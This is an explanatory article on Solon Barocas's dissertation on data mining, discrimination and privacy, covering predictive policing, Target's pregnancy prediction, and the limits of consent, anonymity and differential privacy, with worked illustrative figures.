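# Solon Barocas's dissertation "Panic Inducing: Data Mining, Fairness, and Privacy"

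## The dissertation and the problem it took up

Solon Barocas, a scholar of the ethics of computing, completed his doctoral dissertation, *Panic Inducing: Data Mining, Fairness, and Privacy*, at New York University (NYU) in 2014. It is about data mining, which uses computers to find patterns in recorded cases and then classify or predict new cases from those patterns. By the early 2010s, retailers were mining data to decide which offers to send to whom, and lenders and insurers were mining it to judge their customers. Barocas wanted to explain why this troubled people and whether existing rules on privacy and discrimination could deal with it. Very roughly, he concluded that those rules govern how an organisation collects data and reaches its decisions, while much of the harm comes from inferences and decisions that break none of them.

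Barocas came to the topic from outside computer science. He had degrees in international relations from Brown University and the London School of Economics, according to a profile from his student years, UC Irvine's *Solon Barocas*. He wrote the dissertation in NYU's Department of Media, Culture, and Communication while holding a student fellowship at the law school's Information Law Institute. According to the profile, he studied the challenges that data mining poses to privacy, fairness and autonomy, particularly in marketing and sales. In 2014 he co-founded a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which later grew into a conference of its own, according to World Science Festival's *Solon Barocas*.

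Little about the dissertation is public, and some of it appears under another title. NYU Steinhardt, which houses the department, publishes an abstract of a dissertation by Barocas called "Data Mining: Ethics, Ethos, Episteme". This is almost certainly the same work, since the author and department match and the abstract opens with nearly the same words as the student profile. The listing doesn't include an adviser or committee. Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy theorist then at NYU, is the likeliest adviser because she and Barocas published two papers together in 2014 on the dissertation's privacy theme, but co-authorship doesn't prove it. The abstract gives the order of the argument and its conclusions, but the detailed reasoning has to come from the papers Barocas published around the dissertation, any of which may differ from the chapter closest to it.

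### Rules from examples

In NYU Stern's *PhD student Solon Barocas on data mining*, Barocas told an interviewer that data mining is very hard to explain and that he thought of it as a particular form of machine learning. Machine learning programs get their rules from examples instead of from a programmer. They do this by induction, which means drawing a general rule from particular cases and applying it to new ones. The *Introduction* to a textbook Barocas later co-wrote gives the example of employers who notice that people who studied mathematics do well in finance, and who could check this hunch against their records.

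Suppose a bank has records of 100 analysts it hired. Forty studied mathematics, and managers rated 30 of them as good. Of the other 60, managers rated 24 as good. A data mining program can find this gap between 75% and 40% without anyone suspecting it beforehand, because it searches every column in the records for anything that goes with a good rating. It returns the rule that mathematicians are good and others are not, and the bank applies the rule to an applicant who isn't in the records. The rule is right about 66 of the original 100 analysts: the 30 mathematicians rated as good and the 36 others who were not. The 100 records are the training data. The managers' rating is the target variable, the outcome the program tries to predict, and it is the program's only information about who is a good analyst.

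The dissertation's title is probably a pun on "induce," which can describe both how data mining derives rules from data and how news of it causes panic. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), by Barocas and Nissenbaum, uses the technical sense when it describes how the retailer Target could "induce a rule" connecting certain purchases with pregnancy. The dissertation's abstract does not explain the title, so this is only a reading, but it fits what Barocas was saying in public at the time. In the interview excerpted in KDnuggets' *Data mining reputation* (2011), he said he saw an enormous amount of value in data mining and wanted to explain that value without making it sound like snooping. He also suggested that companies ask themselves whether they would be nervous if their practice became widely public, a rule of thumb he admitted was not very sophisticated.

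### The argument of the dissertation

The abstract first discusses the data to be mined. Barocas holds that large datasets reflect earlier views about what exists and what is worth recording, and that recording systems shape the social life they are supposed only to register. At the bank, somebody chose to record degree subject but not patience with junior colleagues. Barocas wants practitioners, policymakers and scholars to examine such systems before they treat the output as objective evidence.

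He then turns to the mining itself and its claims to accuracy. He worries that the push for better accuracy may entrench evaluation methods that cannot detect all the bias and error in a project. The abstract doesn't explain how, but the usual way of testing a program suggests one mechanism. Testers hold back some of the recorded cases, have the program predict them, and count the matches. If the bank's managers underrated women, the held-back ratings contain the same error as the ratings the program learned from, so a program that copies the error will score better than one that avoids it.

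The part on privacy offers a framework for explaining why people experience some inferences as violations. Barocas concentrates on real cases in which the people concerned did not know that anyone could draw the inference and could not have worked it out by their own reasoning. A man who leaves a pharmacy on crutches knows what passers-by will conclude, but a shopper who buys premium birdseed has no idea that the purchase bears on creditworthiness, which Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, mentions as a much-cited correlation. People like the shopper can no longer anticipate what others can infer from their behaviour, so they cannot decide what to reveal. The argument therefore concerns autonomy as well as privacy. It explains why people object to these inferences but leaves open whether every objection is justified.

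The last part discusses what Barocas calls a paradoxical finding from computer science, that attempts to guarantee a fair procedure may conflict with the need for accurate decisions. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply to the bank, and half the men but only a fifth of the women studied mathematics. The rule doesn't use sex, yet 25 men and 10 women get through. On the bank's evidence, degree subject is relevant, but the bank cannot separate this relevant trait from the forbidden one, because sex affects who studies mathematics. Barocas concludes that decisions based only on relevant attributes would still reproduce existing inequality.

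The bank can reply that it is not responsible for who studied what, and that the inequality arose long before anyone applied. Nothing in the abstract refutes this, but under Barocas's argument, whether the reply succeeds depends on whether fairness is only about how the bank decides or also about who ends up with the jobs.

### Protections built around procedure

Procedural fairness means making decisions without prejudice or careless error, and by the same rules for everybody. Distributive justice concerns who ends up with what, even where the procedure was sound. Barocas examined protections for privacy and against discrimination, both of which are mostly concerned with procedural fairness.

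On the privacy side, the starting point is *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare that set out what people now call the Fair Information Practice Principles. In their 2014 paper, Barocas and Nissenbaum trace two familiar safeguards to it. One is informed consent, or notice and consent, under which an organisation tells people how it will use their data and asks them to agree. The other is anonymity, which cuts the link between a record and an identifiable person; the report proposed separate standards for statistical records of that kind. Nissenbaum calls approaches like notice and consent procedural because the organisation has done its duty so long as people receive notice and can refuse, whatever the practice itself involves. She considers the 1973 code largely procedural too.

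Her alternative, contextual integrity, holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

On this view, a tenant who gives a landlord details of their finances loses no privacy, because that is how renting ordinarily works. Inferred information is a harder case. People may happily send their weight and exercise habits to a fitness app, and a company may then be able to infer heart disease from them. Nissenbaum argues that the stricter expectations around a medical diagnosis still apply when someone derives the diagnosis from data with looser expectations. She also concedes that mouse clicks and bare location coordinates appear to have no meaning of their own, so her norms cannot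 be applied to them. She wrote this five years after the dissertation, whose abstract does not mention contextual integrity. The two accounts are still closely related, because what a person could have foreseen, which is Barocas's concern, depends in large part on the norms that Nissenbaum studies.

The other body of protection is US antidiscrimination law, which forbids employers, among others, to disadvantage people by race, sex and certain other traits. Much of it governs how decisions are made, prohibiting prejudice and the open use of a forbidden trait. It also has a doctrine that addresses the effects of neutral practices, though how far that doctrine reaches is contested. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a study of data mining under employment law, concludes that eliminating prejudice will not be enough and that the meanings of "discrimination" and "fairness"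 themselves need re-examination. In *Discrimination by Database*, a review written before the study's journal publication, the legal scholar Grimmelmann (2014) traces the difficulty to a tension that civil rights law has never resolved, between stopping individual acts of discrimination and ending the subordination of whole groups. At the bank, there may be no individual act of discrimination to stop, because whatever bias there was is now part of the records, but there is still much that contributes to the subordination of groups.

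### The talk of October 2012

Barocas had laid out much of this two years before he finished the dissertation. On 22 October 2012 he spoke at a forum on the data-driven economy held by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy. His slides, Barocas (2012), *Hazarding A Guess*, are terse, and the worked numbers below are illustrations that do not appear in them. He thought the difficulties that big data creates for the 1973 principles were obvious, so he covered them quickly and went on to technical issues that he thought people did not yet appreciate.

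One was a tension between fairness and accuracy. Removing traits that are illegal to use but relevant to the outcome makes a model's predictions worse. In the bank example, deleting the column for sex achieves little, because degree subject carries some of the same information. If the bank also deletes degree subject, the program has nothing left to tell people apart by. The best it can do is call everyone good, which is right for 54 of the 100 past analysts instead of 66. Barocas added that, ironically, correcting for hidden discrimination requires collecting exactly the information that the rules put off limits. A bank that never records anyone's sex cannot discover that it let through 25 men and 10 women.

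This tension matters most when the target variable, here the managers' ratings, is free of prejudice. If the ratings were prejudiced, part of the 12-point loss is only lower agreement with that prejudice, which is no reason for regret.

Barocas also described a tension between transparency and accuracy. Complex models are often more accurate than sparse ones, but their complexity makes them inscrutable. A rejected applicant can understand and dispute a rule about mathematics degrees, but would find very little to dispute in a formula that combines a thousand columns.

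The most distinctive part of the talk dealt with discrimination that is neither mistaken nor unlawful. Barocas observed that data mining is discriminatory by design, because its purpose is to sort people. Drawing on the communication scholar Oscar Gandy, he argued that even when the sorting is correct and involves no animus or protected class, it can give people unequal access to information, goods and services, constrain their life chances and make historical disparities worse.

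He took another example from the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, who had argued that profiling changed the aim of policing from reducing crime overall to the narrower goal of raising the chance that each stop would detect a crime. Suppose there are as many drivers of old cars as of new ones, and that 6% of old-car drivers and 4% of new-car drivers carry something illegal. Drivers of old cars then commit 60% of the offences, so police give them 600 of every 1,000 stops. An offender in an old car is now one and a half times as likely to be stopped as an offender in a new one. This violates the principle, also on Barocas's slides, that people who commit the same crime should be equally likely to be punished.

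The disparity grows with repetition. Those 1,000 stops yield 36 offenders in old cars and 16 in new ones, so old cars now account for 69% of recorded offences. If police allocate the next 1,000 stops by the records, their share rises to 77%, even though drivers' behaviour has not changed. Harcourt called this the ratchet effect, and Barocas linked it to stratification and stigma. The police were right about the drivers at the outset and broke no rule about protected classes.

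For remedies, Barocas looked to what he called substantive regulation, which would protect autonomy, non-discrimination and fairness as well as privacy. He said this might require a shift from procedural fairness to distributive justice, and that rigorous technical definitions would be difficult to find. He cited a 2012 paper in which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a program should treat similar people similarly. Somebody still has to define "similar", and people disagree about whether, for example, an applicant to the bank who has a mathematics degree is similar to one who would have taken the degree if her school had taught the subject properly.

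## What critics meant when they called data mining discriminatory

Between 2011 and 2013, regulators, journalists, scholars and people in the industry all complained that data mining was discriminatory, but they had quite different wrongs in mind. In a short 2014 workshop paper, *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas examined a selection of their remarks and asked what each speaker objected to, how data mining caused it, and which principle it violated. The paper overlaps with the last part of the dissertation's abstract, but it isn't clear whether any of it comes from a chapter.

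### Prejudice, missing data and wrong guesses

The most traditional charge is that a company could use data mining to discriminate on purpose. In *Big data is our generation's civil rights issue* (2012), Alistair Croll imagined a company that collects data on the music people listen to, guesses their race from it and then denies them loans. Croll, who chaired Strata, an early series of industry conferences on big data, was building on a blog post by the dating site OkCupid, which had listed words that people of one race or sex used and others rarely did. He argued that anyone could do the reverse and infer people's race from their words or music.

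US law may well forbid what Croll's lender does, but Barocas thinks the problem is enforcing it. The usual way to stop lenders from discriminating by race is to keep race out of their files or forbid them to consider it openly, and a lender who can infer race gets around both. He adds that data mining isn't itself discriminatory here, because the lender was already prejudiced and uses mining as a tool. Croll's solution was to tie data to permitted uses, so that a company could use someone's taste in music to recommend songs but not to decide on a loan. Croll doubted that either encryption or legislation would achieve this in practice.

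Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, gave an example that involves no prejudice. The City of Boston's *Street Bump* describes an app the city built that uses a phone's motion sensor and GPS to detect when a car hits a bump and report the location. Crawford pointed out that fewer people own smartphones in poorer areas, where more members of protected classes live. If two districts have 100 potholes each and the app picks up 60 in one and 20 in the other, a city that divides its repairs in proportion to the reports will do three times as much work in the first. Barocas calls this a sampling bias and thinks its effects could be at least as bad as those of the deliberate discrimination Croll described.

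Crawford and Barocas were both describing what would probably happen if the city relied on the Street Bump app. Gent, in *Beware of the gaps in Big Data*, presents it as something that did happen, writing that the app reported too many potholes in wealthier neighbourhoods. The city's own account has no breakdown by neighbourhood. Its main finding was that sunk manhole covers cause four times as many bumps as potholes do. A White House report from May 2014, which SiliconANGLE (2014) quotes, says the city discovered a "potential problem" during a pilot with its own workers. Street Bump therefore illustrates well how missing data could disadvantage poor residents, but it is weak evidence that they got worse roads.

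David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, worried about companies drawing the wrong conclusion. Someone might spend a few hours looking up deep fat fryers to buy one for a friend or to write a report for cooking school. A data miner could take this as a sign of an unhealthy habit, and the prediction could reach a health insurer or an employer. This can happen to anyone, whatever their race or sex, and it is wrong only because the inference is false.

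Barocas found this complaint very common among privacy and consumer advocates, partly because it is much easier to object to a decision that rests on a mistake. In one remark, Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, listed what tracking data can reveal about people, including their religion and whether they are looking for a new job, then warned that there are many ways to form wrong judgments. Croll's post contains a similar case that Barocas doesn't quote. American Express lowered a man's credit limit partly because other customers of the shops he used had poor repayment records. The company judged him by other people's behaviour, without inferring his race. That behaviour may have been a sound guide to the average customer of those shops but a poor guide to him.

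Barocas also considers whether Croll's complaint about race could be treated as a complaint about mistakes. If race never helps predict whether someone will repay a loan, a lender who uses it is making another faulty inference. He suggests that the journalist Steve Lohr may have had this in mind. But forbidden traits sometimes do help predict the outcome, as Barocas had told the OECD. The argument fails in those cases, because a lender who uses the trait breaks the law without making a mistake.

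### Correct predictions and shared insurance

Julie Brill, an FTC commissioner, was concerned about companies denying people offers because of their health or finances, even when the companies' information was accurate. She worried mostly that consumers rarely know when such information counts against them. Barocas thought more was at stake, and drew on another of Croll's posts, in which Croll argued that our "social safety net is woven on uncertainty." People pool their risks because they can't tell who will need help, so better predictions could make them less willing to share those risks.

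Suppose 1,000 people buy health insurance, and each year 50 of them need treatment costing $20,000. If nobody can tell who the 50 will be, everyone pays $1,000. Now suppose an insurer mines its data and identifies 200 people who account for 40 of the 50 cases. It can charge them $4,000 each and everyone else $250. If it could identify all 50 in advance, they would each pay $20,000, which is the same as having no insurance.

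The insurer can reply that the other 800 were paying $750 a year too much, and that it is fair to charge people what they are likely to cost. This is a serious argument, especially where people can control the risk, but it is less persuasive if the 200 were born with a heart condition. The complaint doesn't depend on race, sex or any error in either case, and more accurate predictions make the problem worse. To keep the pool together, somebody would have to stop insurers from using information that is true and relevant.

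### Predictive policing

The last charge is about predictions that help to make themselves true. Jason Schultz, a legal scholar, said that predictive policing reinforces its own data by redirecting resources to the areas it picks out. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the records show 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. If the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, every offence it finds there widens the gap in the records. Unlike Harcourt's ratchet, which needed a real difference between two groups of drivers, this loop can start from a chance difference in the records.

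Barocas says the charge against predictive policing differs from all the others because the police introduce the bias by acting rationally on the predictions. The bias becomes discrimination in the more traditional sense if members of protected classes live in the heavily patrolled areas, since they are then more likely to be caught than other people who commit the same crime.

The best-known program of this kind, PredPol, borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes. It treats each recorded crime as temporarily raising the chance of another nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the explanation that this works better for earthquakes because seismographs are everywhere and record a quake wherever it happens, while police mostly find crime where they are looking.

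Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, tested the charge by simulating 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, using 207,447 crimes recorded there in 2019 and 2020. They compared PredPol with traditional hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime was densest over the past month or year. Each day the program assigned officers to neighbourhoods, where each officer had an independent 50% chance of detecting any given crime. The program then learned from the detected crimes before assigning officers again. The team ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), whether the program also learned from crimes the public reported, and whether it used all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

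PredPol's treatment of different neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the one-year map. Yet over the 300 days PredPol was on average the most accurate program in seven settings, and in six it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. Semsar and colleagues warn that it could lose this advantage over a longer period, because its bias was growing faster.

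Schultz was therefore right about the mechanism, at least in simulation, but older and simpler methods have the same problem. It's also hard to predict who will suffer. The extra policing tended to go to Black neighbourhoods when PredPol was trained on aggravated assaults, and to White ones when it was trained on all crimes. The simulation has two important weaknesses. It treats recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes that happened, so it can't detect bias already in the records, and it assumes that patrols don't deter anybody.

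The assumption about deterrence is probably false. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri 2021) studied a US police force that used PredPol to choose 500-by-500-foot squares for officers to patrol on each shift. In November 2019 the force added two kinds of burglary to the crimes it was predicting, which changed the squares on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers had been told to patrol with similar ones that were no longer on their maps. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 squares. Weaker evidence suggested that they also led to more recorded traffic incidents and more traffic arrests of Black people. The effect of patrols on later predictions therefore depends on which crimes the program learns from. If it learns from burglaries and patrols prevent them, a patrolled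 area will look safer and the police will move on. If it learns from minor offences that officers record only when they are present, the area will look worse and they will stay.

### Three routes and two ideas of fairness

Barocas sorts the critics' charges into three ways data mining can lead to discrimination. A decision-maker can use it to hide an intention to disadvantage a protected class, as Croll's lender does. The mining can go wrong in ways that seem avoidable, as in Crawford's and Vladeck's examples. Or data mining can make a decision-maker much better at telling people apart, as Brill and Croll feared would happen in insurance.

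Barocas doesn't say where Schultz's charge belongs, and it doesn't fit neatly into one category. Part of it is about error, since the records come to misstate how much crime each area has. Police could correct for this by accounting for how much time they had spent in each area. The rest is Harcourt's objection to profiling, which would apply even if the records were perfect.

Hidden prejudice and avoidable error both violate procedural fairness. If the lender stops considering race and Boston finds the missing potholes, the critics have nothing left to object to. The insurer has no such flaw to correct, so anyone who objects to what it does must object to who ends up paying, and that requires a principle of distributive justice. Street Bump does not fit this division perfectly, because Crawford would probably not have spoken of discrimination if the app had missed potholes equally in rich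 and poor areas.

These ideas of fairness can require opposite remedies. Suppose an insurer raises the price for 100 people because they looked up deep fat fryers, and 60 of them do eat badly. Vladeck's argument would protect the 40 people the insurer has misjudged, while Brill's would protect the 60 it has judged correctly. If the insurer then bought everyone's grocery records and worked out who eats badly, it would fully answer Vladeck's complaint, but the 60 would still be in the position that worried Brill, and the insurer would know much more about all 100 people.

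The three routes also apply to a complaint that Barocas didn't include. PBS reported that civil rights leaders had told the White House about employers who map where job applicants live and rate them accordingly. An employer might do this to avoid hiring people of a certain race, or because it mistakenly believes that people who live far away quit sooner. The belief might also be correct, and the practice would still keep people in poor areas out of jobs in the suburbs. To tell which route the complaint fits, we would need to know the employer's motives and whether distance predicts who quits.

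Barocas chose his quotations rather than sampling them, so they can't show how common each kind of complaint was. When he says that complaints about error are exceedingly common, or that commentators increasingly reject purely procedural remedies, he relies on his general knowledge of the debate. The people he quotes are also a narrow group. None represents a civil rights organisation, although a coalition of such organisations published principles for big data in 2014, according to Upturn's *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*. A different selection might have included a kind of complaint that his scheme leaves out.

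### The complaint that critics were too vague

Some scholars had become impatient with claims that never specified what the discrimination consisted of, and Barocas cites a 2013 article by Jules Polonetsky and Omer Tene as an example of their alarm. He thought it was a mistake to dismiss the critics for this. In his view, the public remarks about data mining reflect the decades-old dispute over what discrimination is, which Grimmelmann also found unresolved in civil rights law.

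This is a good defence of the critics against the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't make any particular accusation clearer. A regulator writing a rule for insurers still has to know whether the problem is false inferences or true ones. Barocas largely accepts this. He expected critics to find it harder to keep switching between the two ideas of fairness as people noticed that these ideas call for different policies.

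Greater precision would not settle the matter either. *Ethical and Political Issues in Data Mining* (2018), a statistician's online notebook, describes a program that learns from English text that "doctor" usually refers to a man. The program is right about how people use the word, and that usage results from generations of sexism. Whether anyone should use the pattern depends on what the program is for and on what kind of society people want, which they disagree about. Barocas warned that clarity would be uncomfortable for the critics too. Those who had relied on Vladeck's argument would have to say whether they still objected once the insurer had stopped making mistakes.

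## Target's pregnancy prediction and the limits of consent and anonymity

In 2002 two marketers at Target, an American chain of general stores, asked a newly hired statistician, Andrew Pole, whether he could tell which customers were pregnant even if they didn't want the company to know. Duhigg's *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012) described what Pole built. Two years later Barocas and Nissenbaum used it as an example in two papers on privacy. They argued that informed consent and anonymity would fail against predictions like Pole's even if companies implemented both perfectly.

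The longer paper, Barocas and Nissenbaum's *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), is also the best evidence of how this work relates to the dissertation. A footnote cites a dissertation chapter called "How Data Mining Discriminates" as part of "Panic Inducing", while the bibliography puts it in "Data Mining: Episteme, Ethos, and Ethics". NYU lists the second title with the words in a different order, which is further evidence that both titles refer to one work. The citation doesn't show that the privacy argument comes from the dissertation, because the cited chapter is about discrimination. The subject matter is a better reason to connect them. The dissertation's abstract doesn't mention Target, but it discusses inferences that people could not have foreseen, and Target's customers would have had trouble foreseeing the pregnancy prediction.

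### What Target did

People rarely change where they shop, but they often do around the birth of a child. Birth records are usually public, so new parents hear from many retailers at once. Target wanted to reach women earlier, in the second trimester.

Target already tracked regular shoppers under a Guest ID, which linked their purchases to details such as their age and the part of town they lived in. It also ran a baby-shower registry, where women gave their due dates. Pole looked at how these women's shopping changed as the date approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, for example, and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc during the first 20 weeks. He used purchases of about 25 products to give each shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date. He then applied this method to every regular female shopper in Target's national database,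 which produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

Barocas and Nissenbaum get one detail wrong, though it doesn't affect their argument. They write that the registered women had told Target they had given birth, but Duhigg reports that the women had disclosed their due dates.

Nobody outside Target knows how well its pregnancy score worked. Duhigg relied on Target employees, including Pole until the company told Pole to stop talking. Duhigg gives no error rate, and his figure of an 87% chance of pregnancy comes from an employee's story about a fictional shopper. Target responded that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information but wouldn't say which ones.

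The best-known part of the story is the least well supported. An employee told Duhigg that a man had complained to a store near Minneapolis about the coupons for baby clothes and cribs that his daughter, a high school student, had received. He later learned that she was pregnant and apologised. In a popular retelling, Target had worked this out before her father did. Eric Siegel, who founded a conference series on predictive analytics, thought this very unlikely, according to KDnuggets' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (2014). An essay reposted as AI Incident Database's *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020) also rejects it. Even if the conversation happened, it doesn't show that Pole's score selected the coupons. A retailer that sent crib coupons to a million homes at random would reach some pregnant teenagers. Barocas and Nissenbaum don't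 rely on the anecdote.

Target found that some women reacted badly to advertisements for baby products. It began mixing in ads for things that pregnant women would never buy, such as a lawn mower next to the diapers, so that the selection looked random. An executive told Duhigg that women used the coupons as long as they didn't think anyone had spied on them. Barocas had suggested in 2011 that companies ask whether they would be nervous if a practice became widely public, and Target was clearly nervous about customers learning of this one.

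### Asking permission

One remedy is to tell customers what will happen to their data and ask them to agree. Barocas and Nissenbaum agree that hardly anyone reads or understands privacy policies, but they think clearer writing would not solve the problem. They describe a "transparency paradox" in which a short notice omits details that people need for their decision, while a complete one would overwhelm them.

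A company also cannot give notice of uses it hasn't thought of. An electricity company that installs smart meters can tell customers that it will measure their usage to plan supply. Later it may try to work out how many people live in each house, what appliances they own and when they go on holiday, perhaps after adding data from other firms. It could not have listed these inferences when customers signed up, because it did not yet know what it could learn from the data. Target's registry raises the same problem. Women presumably gave their due dates so that friends could buy presents in time, and they could not have known from that purpose that Target would use the dates to find other pregnant customers.

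### The tyranny of the minority

Even if every customer received perfect notice and made a sensible choice, her privacy would still depend on what other people choose. In an invented example, a shop has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 20,000 are pregnant, and 2,000 of the pregnant customers have joined its registry. The shop uses the registered customers' purchases to derive a rule that flags 60% of pregnant customers and 1% of all others. It then applies the rule to everyone outside the registry.

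| Customers outside the registry | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | 10,800 | 7,200 | 18,000 |
| Not pregnant | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 20,600 | 977,400 | 998,000 |

About 52% of the flagged customers are pregnant, compared with 1.8% of everyone outside the registry. The rule is wrong about nearly half the people it flags, which is too often for a medical diagnosis but acceptable for coupons, because a wasted coupon costs very little. For each woman who joined the registry, the shop has also found more than five pregnant women who told it nothing.

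Suppose one registered woman had refused to give her due date. If 800 of the 2,000 registered women bought unscented lotion, the shop would have put the share at 40% with her data and 39.97% (799 of 1,999) without it. The rule would be the same, and there would still be a 60% chance that it flagged her. Even if half the registered women had refused, the margin of error on the 40% would only have grown from about two percentage points to three.

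Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority, because a few people's willingness to disclose something determines what a company can infer about everyone else. An individual's refusal protects them less as the people who agree become a more representative sample. Once enough people have agreed, the company also has little reason to seek anyone else's agreement.

They cite research on social networks by Alan Mislove and colleagues, who could infer several attributes across a whole network when as few as 20% of users revealed them. The 20% figure is not a general threshold. Mislove's team used people's friendships, which Target did not need, and in the example only a tenth of the pregnant customers had disclosed anything.

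The sample's representativeness matters as much as its size. If nearly everyone on the registry is expecting a first child, and women expecting a third buy different things, the rule will miss many of those women. A person therefore can't hide by refusing alone, though a group could to some extent if its members refused together.

This argument is limited because Target still needs data on each woman's purchases. She can protect herself by avoiding tracking, for example by paying cash and never using coupons, which leaves Target with little data about her. Merely keeping quiet about the pregnancy doesn't protect her. But most people wouldn't go to the trouble of avoiding tracking when they buy lotion unless they knew what the purchase revealed.

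### Anonymous records

Anonymity might protect customers better if it meant that a company didn't know who they were, since the company could then hardly expose them. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that companies usually mean something weaker by the word. These companies leave out names and social security numbers but give each person a lasting code, which lets them recognise that person on every visit. The industry calls this code an "anonymous identifier", though "pseudonym" would be more accurate.

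Anonymization makes it harder for a stranger to connect embarrassing facts to a particular person, but it doesn't limit how the company itself treats people. If the shop replaced every name with a number, it could still show crib advertisements to customer 48,213 whenever she visited its website, or charge her more for a crib. Barocas and Nissenbaum think that anonymity was valuable because it put people out of reach, but the company can still reach this customer without knowing her name.

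Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015), in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, give the example of Whisper, a social media app that promised anonymity. Whisper tracked the movements of a user it described as a sex-obsessed lobbyist, while maintaining that it stored no personally identifiable information.

Computer scientists have mostly worried about re-identification, or matching a name to an anonymous record. This is often easy. The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of the US population. But an analyst can learn about someone without identifying their record. In an example from Narayanan and colleagues, an analyst narrows Alice's medical record down to ten possibilities. If nine of the ten patients have liver cancer, the analyst learns that Alice very probably has it.

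Barocas and Nissenbaum go further, arguing that a company could infer Alice's illness even if she were not in the medical database. It could learn from other people which purchases tend to accompany an illness and then look at what Alice buys. Better anonymisation of the medical files would not protect her, because the company does not need her records.

### Differential privacy

There is a mathematical standard of privacy by which the shop's rule wrongs nobody outside the registry. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result of an analysis. Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, give the definition. An analysis s meets the standard if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one person's data, and for every possible result o,

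Pr[s(d) = o] ≤ e^ε × Pr[s(d′) = o]

A smaller ε makes the standard stricter. If ε is 0.1, one woman's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.105. Analysts usually meet the standard by adding random noise.

The shop could add a little noise to its figures on lotion, and no registered woman could then say that joining had exposed her. Women outside the registry could not complain either, since the shop didn't use their data to find the rule. It has learned about pregnant women in general, much as a doctor does from a clinical trial. Barocas and Nissenbaum object that one person's refusal changes almost nothing, but differential privacy is meant to guarantee that.

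This is a good defence of finding the pattern, but not of applying it to a particular woman. To do that, the shop has to look at her purchases, and her score is useful only if it depends on them. The score therefore cannot meet the standard with respect to her own data, unless ε is so large that the standard protects very little.

Datta and colleagues contrast differential privacy with standards that limit what an observer can learn about someone by any means. By that measure, a flagged woman loses a great deal of privacy, because the shop's estimate that she is pregnant rises from 1.8% to 52%. A ban on all learning of this kind would be unreasonable, since it would rule out much of medicine. The mathematics can't settle whether the shop may apply what it has learned to a woman who kept her pregnancy to herself.

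### Separating harmful inferences from harmless ones

Pan (2016), in *Get to Know Me*, a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, proposes a test that could help. An inference is harmful if it meets three conditions:

- It relies on a correlation that a reasonable person would not expect.
- The inferred information is more sensitive than the information collected.
- Asking for the inferred information directly would have broken the norms of the setting.

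By this test, Netflix does wrong if it infers a customer's sexual orientation from film ratings, but a hospital may calculate a patient's risk of diabetes. Target's pregnancy score probably fails the test. Few people would connect unscented lotion with pregnancy, pregnancy is much more sensitive than a shopping list, and it would be inappropriate for a cashier to ask customers whether they were pregnant. The last point is less clear than it looks, because Target asked for due dates on its registry and women gladly provided them.

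The condition about unexpected correlations resembles the dissertation's concern with what people can foresee. Oddly, though, Target's practice would pass the test once enough people had read Duhigg's article, because a reasonable person would then expect the link between lotion and pregnancy. A pregnant customer would still be no better able to keep her secret. The test also gives no protection to someone who needs prenatal vitamins, since everyone knows what they are for.

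Pan also argues that an inference can be harmful even if nobody acts on it. People who suspect that a company is judging them may become less willing to experiment or to look up an embarrassing illness. This is plausible, but only if people suspect something, and Target placed ads for lawn mowers next to those for baby products to keep customers from suspecting.

### Letting people contest the result

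Crawford and Schultz, two of the critics whose remarks Barocas had collected, propose in *Big Data and Due Process* (2014) to give people rights against the companies that judge them. Like someone before a court, a person could see the evidence, challenge it and appeal. This would at least force a company to reveal that it was making such predictions, a fact Target took care not to disclose.

Being able to correct the prediction would mainly help the 9,800 women whom the shop flagged wrongly. The 10,800 whom it flagged correctly have no mistake to point out, and other women's corrections could make them easier to identify even if they say nothing. If 5,000 of the women who are not pregnant get their flags removed, the share of flagged women who are pregnant rises from 52% to 69% (10,800 of the remaining 15,600).

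Giving people more control over their data has a similar weakness. Dwork and Mulligan (2013) argue in *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair* that such control affects the fairness of companies' classifications only indirectly, at best. Some scholars concluded that privacy was a lost cause and that the law should deal directly with discrimination and other harmful uses of data. Barocas and Nissenbaum disagree, because they think the solution may depend on whether unfair treatment results from an inappropriate flow of information or from something else.

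### What medicine does differently

Barocas and Nissenbaum take their own remedy from medical ethics, where patients are protected by much more than the consent form they sign. Researchers have to convince their peers and an ethics board that the likely benefits of a risky trial justify the risks before they can ask anyone to join, and there are some things that nobody may ask a patient to sign.

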